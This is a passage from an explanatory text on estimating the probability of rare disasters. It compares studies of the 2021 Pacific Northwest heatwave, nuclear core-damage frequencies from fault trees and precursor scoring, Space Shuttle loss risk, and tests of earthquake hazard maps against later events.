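Spatial extreme value models extend the idea behind regional frequency analysis by letting the parameters vary smoothly across the map, rather than fitting one common curve to a group of sites. Each station's estimate draws on data from neighbouring stations, without the need to define regional borders. The models can also separately describe how strongly one heatwave affects many stations at once, so that it isn't counted as many independent events.

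Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, applied such a model to data from 438 American stations, using only records up to 2020. They added one feature at a time and counted the stations where the 2021 temperature exceeded the best estimate of the upper bound.

| Model | Stations above their bound in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Separate curves that depend on greenhouse gases | 38.1% |
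| Also drought, El Niño and urban growth | 28.1% |
| Also parameters that vary smoothly between stations | 10.3% |
| Also the link between stations in one heatwave | 3.4% |

Risser extended the test to 7,992 stations worldwide, holding back 1,541 temperatures far above their stations' usual extremes. For 16.2% of these temperatures, a curve fitted to that station alone very likely had an upper bound high enough to include the temperature. With the full spatial model, the share was 85.7%. Adding drought and other climate conditions to the single-station curves reduced their share from 16.2% to 11.8%, because each short record then had to determine more parameters.

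This is encouraging, but higher bounds make the test easier to pass, and a curve with no upper bound would always pass, however badly it estimated the probabilities. The full model also fitted the ordinary yearly maxima worse than the separate curves did. However, it lowered some bounds that were physically implausible. Some separate curves allowed temperatures more than 20 standard deviations above a typical yearly maximum, whereas the spatial model put most limits at four or five and the highest at seven or eight.

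### Why the estimates disagree

*When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to temperatures at Portland and found a heavy tail, with a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. It attributes the tail to the coastal climate, which skews summer temperatures towards hot extremes. Philip and colleagues estimated a return period of 700 years for Portland, which is within that range, with a lower limit of 70 years.

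McKinnon and Simpson combined pooling with simulation. They first removed the effect of average warming and measured each station's 2021 peak in standard deviations from normal. They then searched a climate model for places anywhere in the Northern Hemisphere with similar latitudes and similar skewness and kurtosis in temperature. For the stations that exceeded 4.5 standard deviations, only 6% of the matching places had a hotter extreme in 8,550 simulated years. That gives a yearly chance of 0.06/8,550, or about 1 in 140,000, which they round to 1 in 100,000.

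| Study | Event | Conditions | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip and colleagues | Regional average of 39.7°C | Global temperature of 2021 | 1,000 years (at least 100) |
| *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* | 46.7°C at Portland | Heavy tail | 300–1,000 years |
| McKinnon and Simpson | The 2021 departure from normal at one of the worst-hit stations | Average warming removed | About 100,000 years |
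| Zhang and colleagues | The 2021 peak at any one station | Greenhouse gases, drought and El Niño state of 2021 | Mostly 3–20 years |

The studies estimate the chances of different events. Zhang and colleagues include places that the heatwave barely touched, such as Nevada, where the 2021 peak had more than a 50% chance. McKinnon and Simpson's figure covers only heat between 15 June and 15 July at the most extreme stations. The heatwave came a month before the usual hottest part of the year, so the same temperature would have been a smaller departure from normal in late July.

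They also assume different conditions. Zhang and colleagues estimated the chance of such heat in a summer with the drought and ocean temperatures of 2021, which is useful for a seasonal forecast. A hospital designer would need the chance averaged over dry and wet summers, which would be lower wherever drought raises temperatures. Philip and colleagues adjusted only for global temperature, but they included the heatwave in the fit, which tends to make it look more common, as on the river Lune.

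The 1 in 100,000 figure depends on the climate model simulating the rarest weather correctly, which no observed record is long enough to check. McKinnon and Simpson point out that people are studying this heatwave because it was so extreme, and that one like it could have happened in many places. Van Loon (2023), in *Comparing Local Versus Hemispheric Perspectives of Extreme Heat Events*, found that heat more than four standard deviations above average occurs less than once a century at a given place but about once every ten days somewhere in the hemisphere.

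This selection effect may not be enough to explain the heatwave. McKinnon and Simpson assume the world has about 30 regions with independent weather. If each region had a 1-in-100,000 chance of such a heatwave every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 3%. Counting other seasons and the many stations within each region would raise that chance. If the return period were 1,000 years, the world would see about three such heatwaves a century on average. McKinnon and Simpson consider bad luck the most likely explanation, but say scientists should re-examine the climate models if similar heatwaves start to occur more often than these probabilities imply.

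## Fault trees and near misses in engineered systems

Engineers can study accidents that have never happened because they know how the parts of a machine depend on one another, much as climate models use the physics of weather to simulate winters that never happened. A nuclear plant's core may never have melted, but pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates. Probabilistic risk assessment combines those rates into an estimate of accident frequency for the whole plant.

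### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a leaking pipe, and splits in two at each safeguard, depending on whether that safeguard works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one safeguard to the component failures that could cause it. If the safeguard fails only when several components all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one component failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is nearly exact when they are small.

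Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cooling pipe leaks once in 100 years on average. Either of two emergency pumps can replace the lost water, and each fails to start one time in 100. If both fail, the operators can connect a backup supply, but one time in 10 they are too slow. If all these failures are independent, the core overheats in this way at a yearly rate of

0.01 × (0.01 × 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.0000001,

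or once in 10 million years. No plant will ever run long enough to check that figure, but engineers can check the failure rates of the pipes and pumps.

Adding up the frequencies of every sequence that ends in a damaged core gives the plant's core-damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year. Models of real plants are very large. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the model for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. It also points out that nobody can prove such a model includes every sequence that could lead to an accident.

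### One cause for several failures

Two pumps may share a manufacturer, a mechanic, a power supply or a room that floods. If p is the chance that a pump fails and β is the share of failures whose cause disables both pumps, the chance that both fail is about

βp + [(1 − β)p]².

With β at 5%, the two pumps in the example fail together about 6 times in 10,000 instead of once, which makes the accident six times as likely. If the shared cause disables all three pumps, adding a third lowers the chance of total failure only from about 5.9 to 5.0 in 10,000, whereas it would cut that chance by a factor of 100 if failures were independent. The result then depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to measure because joint failures are rare.

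In February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have automatically shut down the reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open. An operator shut it down by hand about three seconds later. Both breakers failed again within days, and a sticking latch of the same design caused the failure each time.

Operators can also disable several safeguards at once. In 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, and an operator trying to start the emergency supply shut it off from both generators by mistake. The Leibstadt model includes 142 human actions, but it is much harder to estimate how likely a confused operator is to make a mistake than how likely a pump is to fail.

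### Core melts predicted and observed

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, was the first large assessment of this kind. It estimated that a fleet of 100 reactors would have about 0.005 core-damage accidents a year, or one in 20,000 reactor-years. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) compares this with estimates from more recent studies of 61 American reactors, which range from one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 reactor-years and also average about one in 20,000.

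Siu and colleagues call the agreement largely coincidental. The 1975 study did not quantify the risk from earthquakes, floods or fires inside the plant. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that year led engineers to develop detailed fire models. A French study later found that a reactor can be about as dangerous when shut down as at full power. Adding such hazards raised the estimates, while improvements to the plants lowered them.

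Reactors worldwide had accumulated more than 19,000 reactor-years by the end of 2021, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*. The table lists several accident counts with their exposure and exact 95% Poisson limits.

| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 19,000 | 6,300 | 2,200–31,000 |
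| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 5 | 19,000 | 3,800 | 1,600–12,000 |
| All core damage, with Fukushima counted once (Visualizing Energy) | 10 | 19,000 | 1,900 | 1,000–4,000 |
| A broader count from 2011, listed by Siu and colleagues | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 | 730–2,600 |
| United States only (Three Mile Island) | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 | 690–150,000 |

Whether the record contradicts the 1975 estimate depends on which row one uses. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in 19,000 reactor-years would be 7%, but the chance of five or more would be only 0.3%. The Poisson calculation assumes independent events, and one tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so they should be counted as one accident when testing the estimate. To predict how many reactors will melt, one should count all three.

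The longer counts include early and experimental reactors, such as the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California, and partial melts that released little radiation. WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, puts the total at about 20 if military reactors are included. Most of these accidents happened in reactors unlike the ones the 1975 study analysed. The American record is the closest match, but a single accident is compatible with any rate from one per 690 reactor-years to one per 150,000.

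The 1975 figure was probably too low for the world's reactors as a whole, perhaps by a factor of three, but the American record seems too short to test it for American reactors. The study also left out earthquakes and floods, the hazards that started the Fukushima accident.

### Do all reactors form one population?

Every row of the table treats its reactors as interchangeable, an assumption that Siu and colleagues, writing for the NRC, reject. Risk estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have changed the plants many times since Three Mile Island. They argue that a pooled average is too coarse for deciding what a particular plant should do, but that a large gap between the average and the models' estimates should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

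The best-known defence of pooling is by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015, revised 2017). They argue that insurers have long found stable patterns in the losses of people and firms, even though both learn from their accidents. To get more data than core melts provide, they collected 174 accidents, at sites ranging from uranium mines to power stations, that caused a death or at least $50,000 of damage. They then converted the deaths and damage into dollars.

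Their data confirm that the population has changed. The rate of accidents costing over $20 million fell from the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl in 1986. Since then it has been roughly stable at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year. Rose and Sweeting (2016), by contrast, found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. They estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years.

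The sizes of accidents also changed after 1980. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall may come from plants reporting more small accidents. The fitted tail corresponds to a shape parameter of about 1.8, far above the 0.7 for terrorist attacks, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in the database. A tail this heavy has an infinite mean, so any estimate of the average loss depends on where the analyst cuts the tail off. The expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one could be ten times worse.

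Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and warned of tremendous uncertainty. Their later summary, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2023), uses 216 events and gives a period of 60 to 150 years for the same 50% chance.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A regulator deciding whether one plant needs another generator should use a model of that plant. A government wondering whether any reactor will melt down in the next few decades needs a rate for the whole fleet, and the observed rate is a useful check on the sum of the plant models. Pooling is reasonable for that purpose, provided the analyst allows for the improvement since the 1970s. It would be a poor guide to the risk of a new design, for which plant models give estimates as low as one in 25 million reactor-years.

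### Scoring near misses

The tsunami of March 2011 also flooded Fukushima Daini, near the plant where three reactors melted down. One of Daini's four external power lines survived, and the operators kept the cores cool. A count of core melts would leave out this near miss, but precursor analysis includes it by estimating the conditional probability that the event would have damaged the core.

In the worked example above, suppose that the pipe leaks and one pump fails to start, but the other works. Given one failure, the second pump fails about 6% of the time, and the operators are then too slow one time in 10. The event's score is therefore about 0.006. If a fleet has n such events in T reactor-years, with scores s₁ to s_n, the estimated core-damage frequency is

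(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / T.

The early steps of each accident now come from experience, and only the remaining steps come from the model.

The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. A review committee had recommended analysing such events the year before, and the accident at Three Mile Island then made the recommendation more urgent. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the scoring. If an event disrupts the plant's operation, such as a loss of outside power, the score is the chance of core damage given everything that had failed. If analysts find only a hidden fault, the score is the increase in the chance of core damage over the time the fault lasted. Events scoring at least one in a million count as precursors, and the NRC reports those scoring at least one in 1,000 to Congress as significant precursors.

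Precursors can reveal changes in accident frequency that core melts are too rare to show. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues cite an NRC estimate of about one core-damage accident in 430 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. Their own estimate for American reactors from 1980 onward is one in 17,000 reactor-years, with an 80% range of 12,500 to 25,000 reactor-years. This is close to the estimates from plant models, but the two are only partly independent because the precursor scores come from models of the same kind. The later estimate implies about 0.2 accidents in the 3,440 reactor-years it covers. None happened, which is consistent with the estimate but a weak test of it.

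### Where the sum goes wrong

The NRC gives Three Mile Island a score of 1 in its calculation because the core melted. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues object that this over-counts the accident, because the relief valve that stuck open might have closed, and the same circumstances would not always end in a melt. A sum that weights near misses by their probability of ending in a melt should weight the accident in the same way.

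Planned maintenance can also be counted twice. The plant model already includes an average chance that a pump is out of service, so an analyst who adds the actual outage has to remove that average. When one event affects two reactors, the NRC counts it once for each. In May 2014, for example, two reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut lost outside power together. Counting both is right for a rate per reactor-year, but treating them as independent makes the rate's uncertainty range too narrow.

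Scoring faults separately can understate their combined risk. In 2002 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant turned out to have a corroded reactor lid that might have burst. Debris could then have blocked the drain that returns spilled water to the cooling system, and damaged the pumps. NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* gives separate scores of 4 in 10,000, 3 in 100,000 and 3 in a million. Analysed together, the faults scored 6 in 1,000, about 14 times the sum of the separate scores. The combined score was higher because a burst lid would have created the emergency in which the plant needed the drain and the pumps.

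The sum omits faults that nobody has found. At Arkansas Nuclear One, flood protection was inadequate for 40 years before inspections prompted by the Fukushima accident revealed the problem. The scoring rules count at most one year of such a fault, so most of the risk was never recorded. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes why many kinds of near miss also go unreported.

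A score cannot include a sequence that is missing from the model. Thirty percent of the notable American precursors between 2000 and 2010 were not in the NRC's models until they happened. The models for most plants still leave out internal fires or floods, so analysts have to judge those hazards separately.

Precursors also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period, but two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. An estimate that rests mainly on those two is not much firmer than one made from two events alone. The largest hazards may produce no precursors before they occur. For Japan, Korea and India, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues estimate 1.4 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years without the events of March 2011, and 13.5 with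 them.

### The Space Shuttle

When the Space Shuttle began flying in 1981, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. Earlier rockets had failed more often than either estimate, with 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Some of those failures came from design errors on early flights, so a mature rocket might have failed 1 time in 50.

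Challenger broke apart on the 25th flight, in January 1986. NASA later estimated the risk at each stage of the program, using a model informed by three decades of flights. collectSPACE reported the estimates as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was about 7%. But by the rule of three, 24 flights without a loss rule out only risks above about 1 in 8. The flight record did not support a figure of 1 in 100,000, which would have taken about 300,000 safe flights to establish by counting.

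The reconstruction depends on hindsight, because NASA built the model after losing Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, when it knew what had destroyed them. An analyst in 1981 using the same method with a shorter list of possible failures would have produced a much lower figure. Both accidents had precursors, though. Hot gas had damaged the booster rockets' seals on flights before Challenger was lost, and foam from the fuel tank had hit the shuttle on launches before Columbia's final flight. NASA was reassured when those flights returned safely, whereas a precursor analysis would have examined how close each had come to disaster.

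NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 68, with exact 95% confidence limits of about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19. Few flights had a risk close to that average, because the risk changed so much over the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights. It fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents had shown NASA what to fix, and by the end was almost ten times lower. It also rose at times, such as when NASA gave up safety margin for better performance. This differs from the common assumption among engineers that a new machine becomes steadily safer with each use, as its users find and fix its faults.

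For a technology that changes as people use it, this is a reason to estimate each version's risk separately, and to count successful use as improvement only if somebody has found and removed a cause of failure. However, every major change starts a new short record. All 22 shuttle flights after the loss of Columbia returned safely, but that record alone rules out only risks above about 1 in 7 per flight. The evidence that those flights were safer comes from the model and from knowing what NASA had repaired.

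## Earthquake forecasts compared with later events

Seismologists often publish forecasts before the earthquakes happen, whereas NASA estimated the risk of the early shuttle flights only after it knew what had gone wrong. The forecasts give either a range of dates for an earthquake on one fault or a national map of expected shaking. Later earthquakes have tested some of them.

### How to test a hazard map

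A probabilistic hazard map shows the strength of shaking that has a chosen return period at each place. Building codes commonly use 475 years, which means a 10% chance of stronger shaking in 50 years, or 2,475 years, which means a 2% chance. Nobody can wait that long at one site, so seismologists test many sites together. If earthquakes follow a Poisson process and the map shows the T-year shaking, then after t years the shaking should have exceeded the mapped value at a fraction

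1 − e^(−t/T)

of the sites. This is 10% of the sites after a tenth of the return period, 39% after half of it and 63% after the whole of it. A map whose values no earthquake ever exceeded would be a bad map, because it would make builders pay for strength they did not need.

The formula gives the average over many possible histories, but a region has only one. One earthquake can also shake many neighbouring sites, so records from a thousand sites can provide little more evidence than records from a few. Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, measured the effect by simulating 10,000 histories of a region for which the map was correct by construction. They compared 50 years of shaking with the 500-year map. In a region as quiet as north-west Europe, shaking exceeded the mapped value at 10% of sites on average,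 as expected, but the fraction in single histories ranged from almost none to 90%.

A short test can therefore miss very large errors. In the quiet region, 50 years of data could not reliably show that a map understated the hazard by 93% or overstated it by 200%. If earthquakes were 100 times as frequent, roughly as in California, errors between about −20% and +30% would still go undetected. Vanneste and colleagues consider even that range too optimistic because they left out the largest possible earthquakes.

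Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023) ran such a test on real maps in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*. They counted how often shaking at 143 recording stations exceeded the mapped values between 1973 and 2019. To find the range of counts consistent with each map, they simulated 500,000 periods of 50 years, in which nearby stations shook together. The table gives their results for peak acceleration on Italy's official map.

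| Return period | Exceedances recorded | Range consistent with the map |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 46 | 76–140 |
| 475 years | 8 | 4–19 |
| 975 years | 4 | 1–11 |
| 2,475 years | 2 | 0–5 |

For a 50-year return period, about 110 exceedances were expected. If the stations were independent, the range would be roughly 90 to 130. For slower shaking under one of the other models, the range was 45 to 201. The 50-year maps failed eight of nine tests, always because there were too few exceedances. The 2,475-year maps passed every test, but a count of zero would also have passed, so the tests could not have shown that their values were too high.

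Natural records, such as the balanced rocks near the San Andreas fault, allow longer tests. *Validation of seismic hazard curves using a calibrated 14 ka lacustrine record* uses 14,000 years of lake sediment from the Austrian Alps.

### The largest earthquake in a short record

Mapmakers also have to decide how large an earthquake each fault can produce. In most regions, the number of earthquakes falls about tenfold with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Suppose a region has an earthquake of at least magnitude 7 every 50 years on average, and this pattern continues up to magnitude 9. A century of records then has an 18% chance of containing a magnitude 8 and a 2% chance of containing a magnitude 9. Using artificial earthquake histories, Merino, Stein and colleagues found that the largest event in a catalogue mostly reflects the catalogue's length (*Implications of the short earthquake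 record for hazard assessment and hazard map testing*, 2014).

A short record can also make the largest earthquakes look too frequent. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) describes simulated records half as long as the average interval between earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. No such earthquake occurred in 46% of them, so an analyst would set the maximum size too low. Nearly all the others contained exactly one, which made the rate look twice as high as it was.

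Short records also misled theorists. In 1980 Ruff and Kanamori compared the largest known earthquake in each subduction zone and found that magnitude 9 earthquakes occurred only where a young plate was sinking quickly. This seemed sensible because a young plate is buoyant and should press harder against the plate above it. The pattern implied a maximum of about magnitude 8 for the zone off Sumatra, which produced a magnitude 9.3 earthquake in December 2004. The pattern disappeared once seismologists added that earthquake, older ones known from sediments, and better measurements of plate motion. Stein and colleagues conclude that many subduction zones, perhaps all, can produce a magnitude 9 earthquake.

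### The 2011 Tohoku earthquake

Japan's official forecasters relied on the old rule and on written records, which are detailed enough only from about 1600. They divided the trench off Tohoku, the north-east of the main island, into segments that they expected to break separately in earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8. They gave the segment off Miyagi a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years. Their 2010 map showed less than a 0.1% chance in 30 years of shaking that can damage well-built structures in areas that the 2011 earthquake later hit severely, which is equivalent to a return period of more than 30,000 years.

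On 11 March 2011, five segments broke together in a magnitude 9.0 earthquake. The tsunami overtopped ten-metre sea walls, and more than 19,000 people died or went missing.

Geologists already had evidence of an earlier tsunami on the same coast. A court chronicle describes the great Jogan earthquake of 869, followed by a flood that spread far inland. In the late 1980s researchers found a layer of sand left by the flood beneath the rice fields of the Sendai Plain. Ash from a volcanic eruption in 915 lies just above the sand and helps identify it.

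Sawai, Namegaya and colleagues then examined the sediment at 399 places along 180 kilometres of coast between 2004 and 2010 (*Challenges of anticipating the 2011 Tohoku earthquake and tsunami using coastal geology*, 2012). In several lowlands, the sand reached at least 1.5 kilometres inland from the shoreline of the time. They found older sand layers beneath it, and radiocarbon dates put the intervals between tsunamis at about 500 to 800 years.

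To estimate the earthquake's size, the team simulated the flooding from several possible ruptures and compared it with the extent of the sand. A rupture 200 kilometres long and 100 kilometres wide, with 7 metres of slip, flooded the whole area where sand was found. They reported the corresponding magnitude, 8.4, as a minimum.

Researchers who had reconstructed the 869 Jogan tsunami submitted their results to the government's earthquake headquarters in spring 2010. According to *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami and lessons from the 2011 Tohoku earthquake* (Okamura, 2012), the headquarters spent about a year evaluating the whole Japan Trench and would have announced its conclusions in April 2011. The Tohoku earthquake struck a few weeks before then. Researchers had found the earlier disaster, but the official map did not yet include it, as with the 1804 flood on the Ahr.

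The geologists were right that such tsunamis happen on this coast. Under a Poisson model, an average interval of 500 to 800 years implies a 4% to 6% chance of a tsunami in any 30 years. The official map dealt with shaking rather than tsunamis, but this probability still shows how much the forecasters' assumptions left out.

Their estimate of the interval looks better now than it did in 2011, when the previous known tsunami of this size was 1,142 years earlier. In *Was the 2011 Tohoku tsunami once-a-millennium disaster in the Sendai Plain?*, Sawai, Namegaya and colleagues (2015) report another sand layer above the ash of 915, which they attribute to a tsunami in 1454. That tsunami ran at least a kilometre inland, and a rupture like that of 869 would explain it. If they are right, the gaps between the tsunamis of 869, 1454 and 2011 are 585 and 557 years, both within the predicted range. However,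 there are only two gaps, and the link to 1454 depends on radiocarbon dates.

The estimated size was much too small to predict 2011. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases about eight times as much energy as an 8.4. There were two main reasons for the shortfall:

- The team assumed that the sea had reached only as far as the sand. In 2011 the water went 1 to 2 kilometres beyond the sand it left behind.
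- They did not consider a longer rupture, because the rocky Sanriku coast to the north has few places that preserve sand and lacks the layer of ash. Sugawara, Goto and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the magnitude of the 869 Jogan tsunami using sedimentary deposits*, likewise blame the few finds outside Sendai Bay.

"Magnitude 8.4 or larger" is a censored observation, and it may well have been correct as a lower bound. It misleads only if a planner ignores "or larger". Okamura defends the caution, arguing that officials would have ignored a larger estimate that lacked clear evidence.

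The error in magnitude mattered less on the Sendai Plain, where the floods of 869 and 2011 covered similar areas. Sawai and colleagues think their findings might have saved lives there by improving evacuation maps. Okamura is less sure, because preparations take time and the team's lectures and press coverage before 2011 had changed little.

The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Key points for the National Seismic Hazard Maps* describes a later edition of the official map, which lists the Sendai Plain among the areas most likely to have strong shaking. The government has also told planners to assume the largest possible earthquake and tsunami. Okamura objects that earth science cannot yet determine how large an earthquake can be, so planners may now assume needlessly large ones.

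### Parkfield

At Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in central California, seismologists correctly forecast the place and size of an earthquake but not its date. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985 the US Geological Survey forecast with 95% confidence that the next would come within five years of 1988, and seismologists installed instruments along the fault to record it.

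No earthquake occurred during the forecast period. The next one came in 2004, 38 years after the previous one, and the instruments detected no warning signs. Stein and colleagues say it is unclear whether this was the predicted earthquake, eleven years late, or a random one.

The past intervals ranged from 12 to 32 years, with a standard deviation of 7 years. If the intervals follow a normal distribution, a standard 95% prediction range based on only five of them runs from almost zero to 44 years, which places the next earthquake between 1966 and about 2010. That range includes 2004, but it would have been too wide to be of much use in deciding when to have the instruments ready. The forecast failed because it claimed far more precision than five intervals could support.

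### A quiet century in California

Biasi and Scharer (2019), in *The current unlikely earthquake hiatus at California's transform boundary paleoseismic sites*, found that no earthquake had broken the ground in the past 100 years at any of the main trench sites on the San Andreas, San Jacinto, Elsinore and Hayward faults. They chose sites unlikely to have ruptured together, so that they could treat them as independent, and estimated the chance of a gap this long at about 0.3% under a Poisson model. Common renewal models did not predict the gap either.

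The 0.3% figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on how one combines the sites and removes earthquakes counted twice. Biasi and Scharer also say that the gap is about three times the average time between earthquakes at these sites taken together. A Poisson process with that average would produce about three earthquakes per century and a quiet century 5% of the time, whereas a 0.3% chance implies an average of nearly six. People also noticed the gap before anyone calculated its probability. If each century has a 0.3% chance of being this quiet, the chance of at least one such century in a thousand years is 3%.

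Biasi and Scharer consider several explanations:

- The past century may simply have been lucky.
- Something may raise and lower earthquake activity on all these faults together over long periods. The sites would then not be independent, and a quiet century would be much less surprising.
- The models of recurrence may be incomplete in some other way.
- Errors in dating could hide long gaps at single sites, but not across all of them.

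If average intervals are 16% longer, as McPhillips found after allowing for doubtful trench evidence, the probability rises from 0.3% to about 0.7%, which is still low. The second explanation has the most serious consequences for forecasting, because the quiet could end on several faults at about the same time, but a single gap is not enough evidence to distinguish it from luck.

### The dispute over hazard maps

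After the Tohoku earthquake, the seismologist Robert Geller pointed out that every earthquake since 1979 that killed ten or more people in Japan had struck a place where the official map showed a relatively low probability. He concluded that the map and the methods behind it should be discarded. Stein, Geller and Liu extended the criticism to other countries. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China killed more than 80,000 people on a fault that had seemed safe because it had few recent earthquakes. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti also struck a fault mapped as low hazard. In Christchurch, New Zealand, an aftershock in 2011 shook the ground harder than the map predicted for the next 10,000 years.

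Stein and colleagues attribute the failures of earthquake hazard maps to wrong physics, wrong assumptions, missing data and bad luck, and argue that the first three are common. Where data are scarce, a map depends on what its makers already believe. One map of North Africa showed the greatest danger around the site of a 1980 earthquake, but the next two large earthquakes struck elsewhere. In simulations of Canada's east coast where earthquakes were equally likely everywhere, the apparent clusters and gaps took 8,000 to 11,000 years to even out. They want mapmakers to publish the uncertainty in their maps and to test them against simple alternatives, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere.

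In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied to a shorter version of this argument that the same critics had published in 2011. They were not persuaded to discard the method, which engineers rely on worldwide. They thought the critics had confused observations of where earthquakes occur with calculations of how strongly the ground will shake.

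Geller's list selects earthquakes by deaths, which depend on buildings, population and tsunamis as well as on shaking. In 2011 the tsunami did far more damage than the shaking. Even if a 475-year map is perfect, shaking exceeds its values at about 0.2% of sites in an average year, so people can always find apparent failures.

The Wenchuan earthquake is weaker evidence that the hazard map was wrong than it first appears. Satellite measurements showed the two sides of the fault moving only 1 to 3 millimetres a year relative to each other. At that rate, 5 metres of slip takes between 1,700 and 5,000 years to build up, and an earthquake that rare has little effect on a map for a 475-year return period. Even a correct map could have left people unprepared, because 475 years was too short a return period for deciding how safe their buildings should be.

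The critics have a stronger case with Tohoku. Sediments show that similar tsunamis had struck before, and the map left such earthquakes out, so bad luck is a poor explanation. However, the error was in the assumed maximum magnitude, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that any other method would have failed with the same assumption. The failure therefore supports their call for testing and published uncertainties more than it supports abandoning probabilistic maps.

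The proposed tests proved hard to interpret. Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016), in *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps*, used 510 years of Japanese records. Uniform and randomly shuffled maps did better than the official ones when judged by the fraction of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped value, but the official maps did better when judged by how closely mapped and observed shaking agreed at each site. The fraction alone is a weak test because a map with the same value everywhere passes if shaking happens to exceed that value at the right number of sites.

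### Maps that seemed to predict too much shaking

Researchers who compared whole maps with historical records found that the maps predicted more shaking than was recorded, whereas the critics' examples were of maps that predicted too little. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024) bring together results from five countries in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*

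| Map | Years of records | Sites expected to exceed the map | Sites that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 475 years | 162 | 29% | 6% |
| Japan, 475 years | 510 | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal, 475 years | 379 | 55% | 7% |
| France, 475 years | 507 | 66% | 34% |
| Italy, 2,500 years | 1,008 | 33% | 3% |

Both findings can be true because the critics looked mainly at places where a large earthquake had just happened. In *Do PSHA maps overpredict or are there shaking deficits in the historic record?* (2021), Salditch and Stein took the results to imply that hazards are often overestimated, but they did not decide whether the maps or the records were at fault.

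The Californian records come from newspapers, questionnaires and other accounts of 62 earthquakes since 1857. Researchers convert each account into an intensity, a grade based on what people felt and what broke. The maps give ground acceleration instead, so comparing them with the records requires an equation that converts one measure into the other.

Salditch and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap in California. Allowing for soft or hard ground widened it slightly. Using the median of the alternative hazard models instead of their mean, which a few high estimates pull upward, narrowed it by about 10%. The map also includes small earthquakes that the historical records miss. In *Exploring the Effect of Minimum Magnitude on California Seismic Hazard Models*, Gallahue, Salditch and colleagues (2023) found that removing earthquakes below magnitude 6 narrowed the gap by 10% to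 20%, and removing those below 6.6 narrowed it by 30% to 35%.

The conversion equation mattered most. It works well for the typical shaking in an earthquake but overestimates intensity when the acceleration is well above average for that earthquake's size and distance. Such cases make up most of the long-return-period maps. One likely reason for the overestimate is that damage also depends on how long the shaking lasts and how fast the ground vibrates, so a brief spike in acceleration may do little harm. Correcting the equation closed 40% to 70% of the gap in California. Salditch and colleagues expect a similar improvement elsewhere because other countries derive their equations in the same way. They found no evidence of an underlying problem with the maps.

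Seth Stein, a co-author who had been one of the leading critics of the maps, now says "it looks like there's no fundamental problem with them", according to Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?*.

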